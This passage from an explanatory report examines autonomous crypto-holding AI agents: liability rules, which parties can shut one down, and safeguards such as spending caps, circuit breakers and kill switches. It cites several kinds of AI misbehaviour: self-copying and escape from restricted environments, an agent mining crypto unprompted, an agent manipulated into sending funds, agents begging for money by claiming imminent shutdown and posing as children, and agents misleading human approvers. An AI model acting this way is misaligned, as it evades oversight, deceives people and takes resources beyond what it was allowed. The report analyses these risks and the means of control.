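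They would let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and would also keep those who materially enable or benefit from it liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. In the example, the victims could then pursue the developer. *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability for owners, as in ordinary companies, which would generally leave the $40,000 out of the victims' reach. A compulsory $50,000 bond would cover the loss under either rule, but hardly any current agent could afford one, so a person would have to post it and the agent would again depend on a sponsor.

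*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects even company-style legal personality for AI and calls personhood for leading systems "both unjustified and disastrous". Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to keep control of AI, and they also want registration and decisions that humans can read. Aguirre belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, Baeyaert takes a middle position, supporting limited legal recognition in particular fields while keeping humans ultimately liable.

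The dispute depends largely on whether the agent's liability replaces its owner's or adds to it. If the agent's liability is additional, victims gain a second source of compensation, and the objection that the entity shields its owner from liability becomes much weaker. But owners then have much less reason to set up the entity, and the agents most likely to do harm would probably stay outside the scheme.

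### Who can stop an agent today

Several parties can already stop an agent without agreement on who is to blame, though most of them control only one part of it.

| Who | What they can do | What the agent may have left |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Switch off the machine | Its money, if an approved copy can start elsewhere |
| Model company | Close the account or withdraw the model | Its machine and money, and access to other models |
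| Whoever approves code | Install a different program | Nothing, if the new program can use the key |
| Wallet company | Refuse to sign payments | A balance it can see but not spend |
| Stablecoin issuer | Block the address | Ether and other currencies |
| Court | Order any of these parties to act, or penalise the operator | Whatever is beyond the court's reach |

Courts have the broadest legal power to stop an agent, but they need others to carry out their orders. A judge could order Circle to block an address or a hosting company to turn off a server, once someone has connected the agent to that address or server. Making that connection is simple when a known company controls the agent, but if the operator is anonymous, the harm may be done before the investigation ends. There is no well-known case of a court shutting down an on-chain agent, so it is unclear how quickly one could do it.

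Switching off the machine stops the agent from making decisions but may leave its money out of reach. Blocking its USDC preserves that money for victims, but the program can keep posting and trading with any other assets it has. A court that wanted both to stop the agent and to compensate its victims would need at least two companies to cooperate.

### The warning about unstoppable agents

In their IC3 survey, Allen and colleagues warn about "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody can shut down and may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody could launch one deliberately, perhaps maliciously, or an ordinary service agent could escape its restricted environment and copy itself.

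The survey's evidence for the danger is mixed. The length of tasks that leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the evaluation group METR. In tests, existing models have made working copies of themselves on the same machine. Spreading to outside infrastructure is harder. Another study found that models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence, and that they had particular trouble with identity verification.

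An agent's lack of legal standing therefore provides some protection, which critics of that status rarely consider. A requirement that keeps an honest agent from opening an account also slows one that is trying to escape. Registering a company in an agent's name could weaken this protection unless the registration came with real supervision.

Allen and colleagues think an agent could become dangerous even without a harmful goal, because money and continued operation are useful for almost any objective and the agent may pursue them in ways its developer didn't intend. A bad reputation forms only after the damage is done, and no platform can reverse a payment on a blockchain. The survey therefore recommends rules that act before or during the harm, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. How to detect and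 stop an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls remains an open research question.

When Allen and colleagues released the survey in June 2026, its co-editor Ari Juels said that naively combining crypto with AI models "can be like soldering Jell-O", contrasting crypto's strict rules with the models' unpredictability.

### The safeguards Marino and Juels propose

Juels had made a similar case with Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge in 2025, so the two warnings aren't independent. Marino and Juels argue that crypto creates new kinds of AI harm because nobody can easily block or reverse an agent's transactions, trace them to it, or stop its contracts from paying accomplices automatically. The latest version of their paper opens with three incidents:

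- An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.
- An attacker got AIXBT, an agent that posts about crypto, to send about $100,000 worth of ether.
- Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so.

Their proposals fall into four groups. Developers should test agents for harmful uses of crypto before giving them access to it, and test all other agents for the ability to learn such uses on their own. Blockchain tools for agents should have limits on funding and spending, wallets that need a human's signature, reversible transactions, and kill switches in the contracts that agents create. Wallet companies and exchanges should monitor agents' accounts and look for signs of agents elsewhere. Platforms that can freeze funds could demand proof of human approval,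 such as a fingerprint, for unusual transactions.

A cap on each payment would have prevented most of the loss in the first two incidents. It would not have stopped the Alibaba agent, which had no authority to deal in crypto at all, so that case supports the broader testing. Kill switches have a similar gap because they work only if the contract's author includes one, which a careful developer will do but an agent running a fraud has no reason to do.

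Marino and Juels want the restrictions to apply only to agents, so that human users of blockchains will accept them. But they argue that agents are hard to distinguish from humans on a blockchain, and TRM Labs had the same difficulty with x402 payments. Controls that apply only to known agents would miss many unidentified ones, and controls broad enough to catch those would also burden people.

They concede that stablecoin freezes and identity checks at exchanges can reduce these harms, and that Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once. Agents could still turn to exchanges with lax checks, and stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the freezes. Human approval could also fail, because an agent might mislead the person giving it.

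### Will the present limits last?

Qu and colleagues respond to several reasons for thinking that fully independent agents won't appear, the most important of which are cost, central control and the law. They argue that each obstacle can delay such agents or make them rarer but can't rule them out.

**Cost.** They accept that most agents can't cover their costs yet, but reply that an agent needs only one profitable niche and that costs are falling. Part of their evidence for the difficulty is a 2.5 percent success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which has since risen. Better models have strengthened their reply, but it remains unconfirmed because the public accounts of on-chain agents haven't shown a comparable rise in earnings.

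An agent can also keep running without earning anything. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI agents bombarded the news site Futurism with requests for $20, saying they would otherwise be shut down. Some pretended to be children. At $1 an hour, $20 runs MiniMax's M2.5 for 20 hours, but it would run one of build or die's mostly idle agents, at 17 cents a day, for nearly four months. Running costs therefore protect against unwanted agents less than the scarcity of profitable agents suggests, particularly if an agent lies.

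**Central control.** Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can spread across several providers and countries and pay from its own wallet, so control by companies or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". This is hard to refute, because blocking any number of agents doesn't prove that another couldn't get through. But the argument is about what agents could do, and those in operation depend more on particular companies. Spore.fun's agents reached a fifth generation while still running only on the machines of one company, Phala. Most x402 payments on Base go through Coinbase's facilitator, and most sellers want USDC, which Circle can freeze.

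An agent that uses a freely downloadable model still needs a machine to run on, and models' trouble with identity checks suggests that moving between providers is harder than the reply implies. No agent with a public record has faced a serious attempt by several companies to shut it down, so it is unknown whether one would survive.

The paper argues that legal liability deters only an owner whom the authorities can identify, and that an agent might keep running after its owner has lost interest or control. People who act out of ideology or malice may not care about the risk. The paper also cites past projects, such as Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, as evidence that developers will build such agents anyway.

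Those two examples support the reply less than they seem to, because a known person or company was behind each. All seven projects compared earlier also had an identifiable owner, developer or host who could stop the agent. Current law can reach these people, even if it is unclear what they would be liable for. The law does have a gap when the developer is anonymous, but regulating hosts and stablecoin issuers could still make such an agent more expensive to run.

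Qu and colleagues favour this kind of indirect measure, such as monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing and requiring proof that a human is involved in sensitive settings. But services built for agents, including those that sell over x402, exist to let programs buy without a human. A check strict enough to stop a runaway agent from using such a service would also stop many of the service's paying customers.

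Commercial interest may keep most developers in control of their agents for a while. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent's independence protects its developer's income from suspended accounts and changes in platform rules. But they expect the first self-copying agents to share a wallet with their developer or pass surplus money to one, because this is more profitable for the developer. A developer who can empty a shared wallet can cut off funding to the agents that depend on it, and a court that finds the developer can order them to do so.
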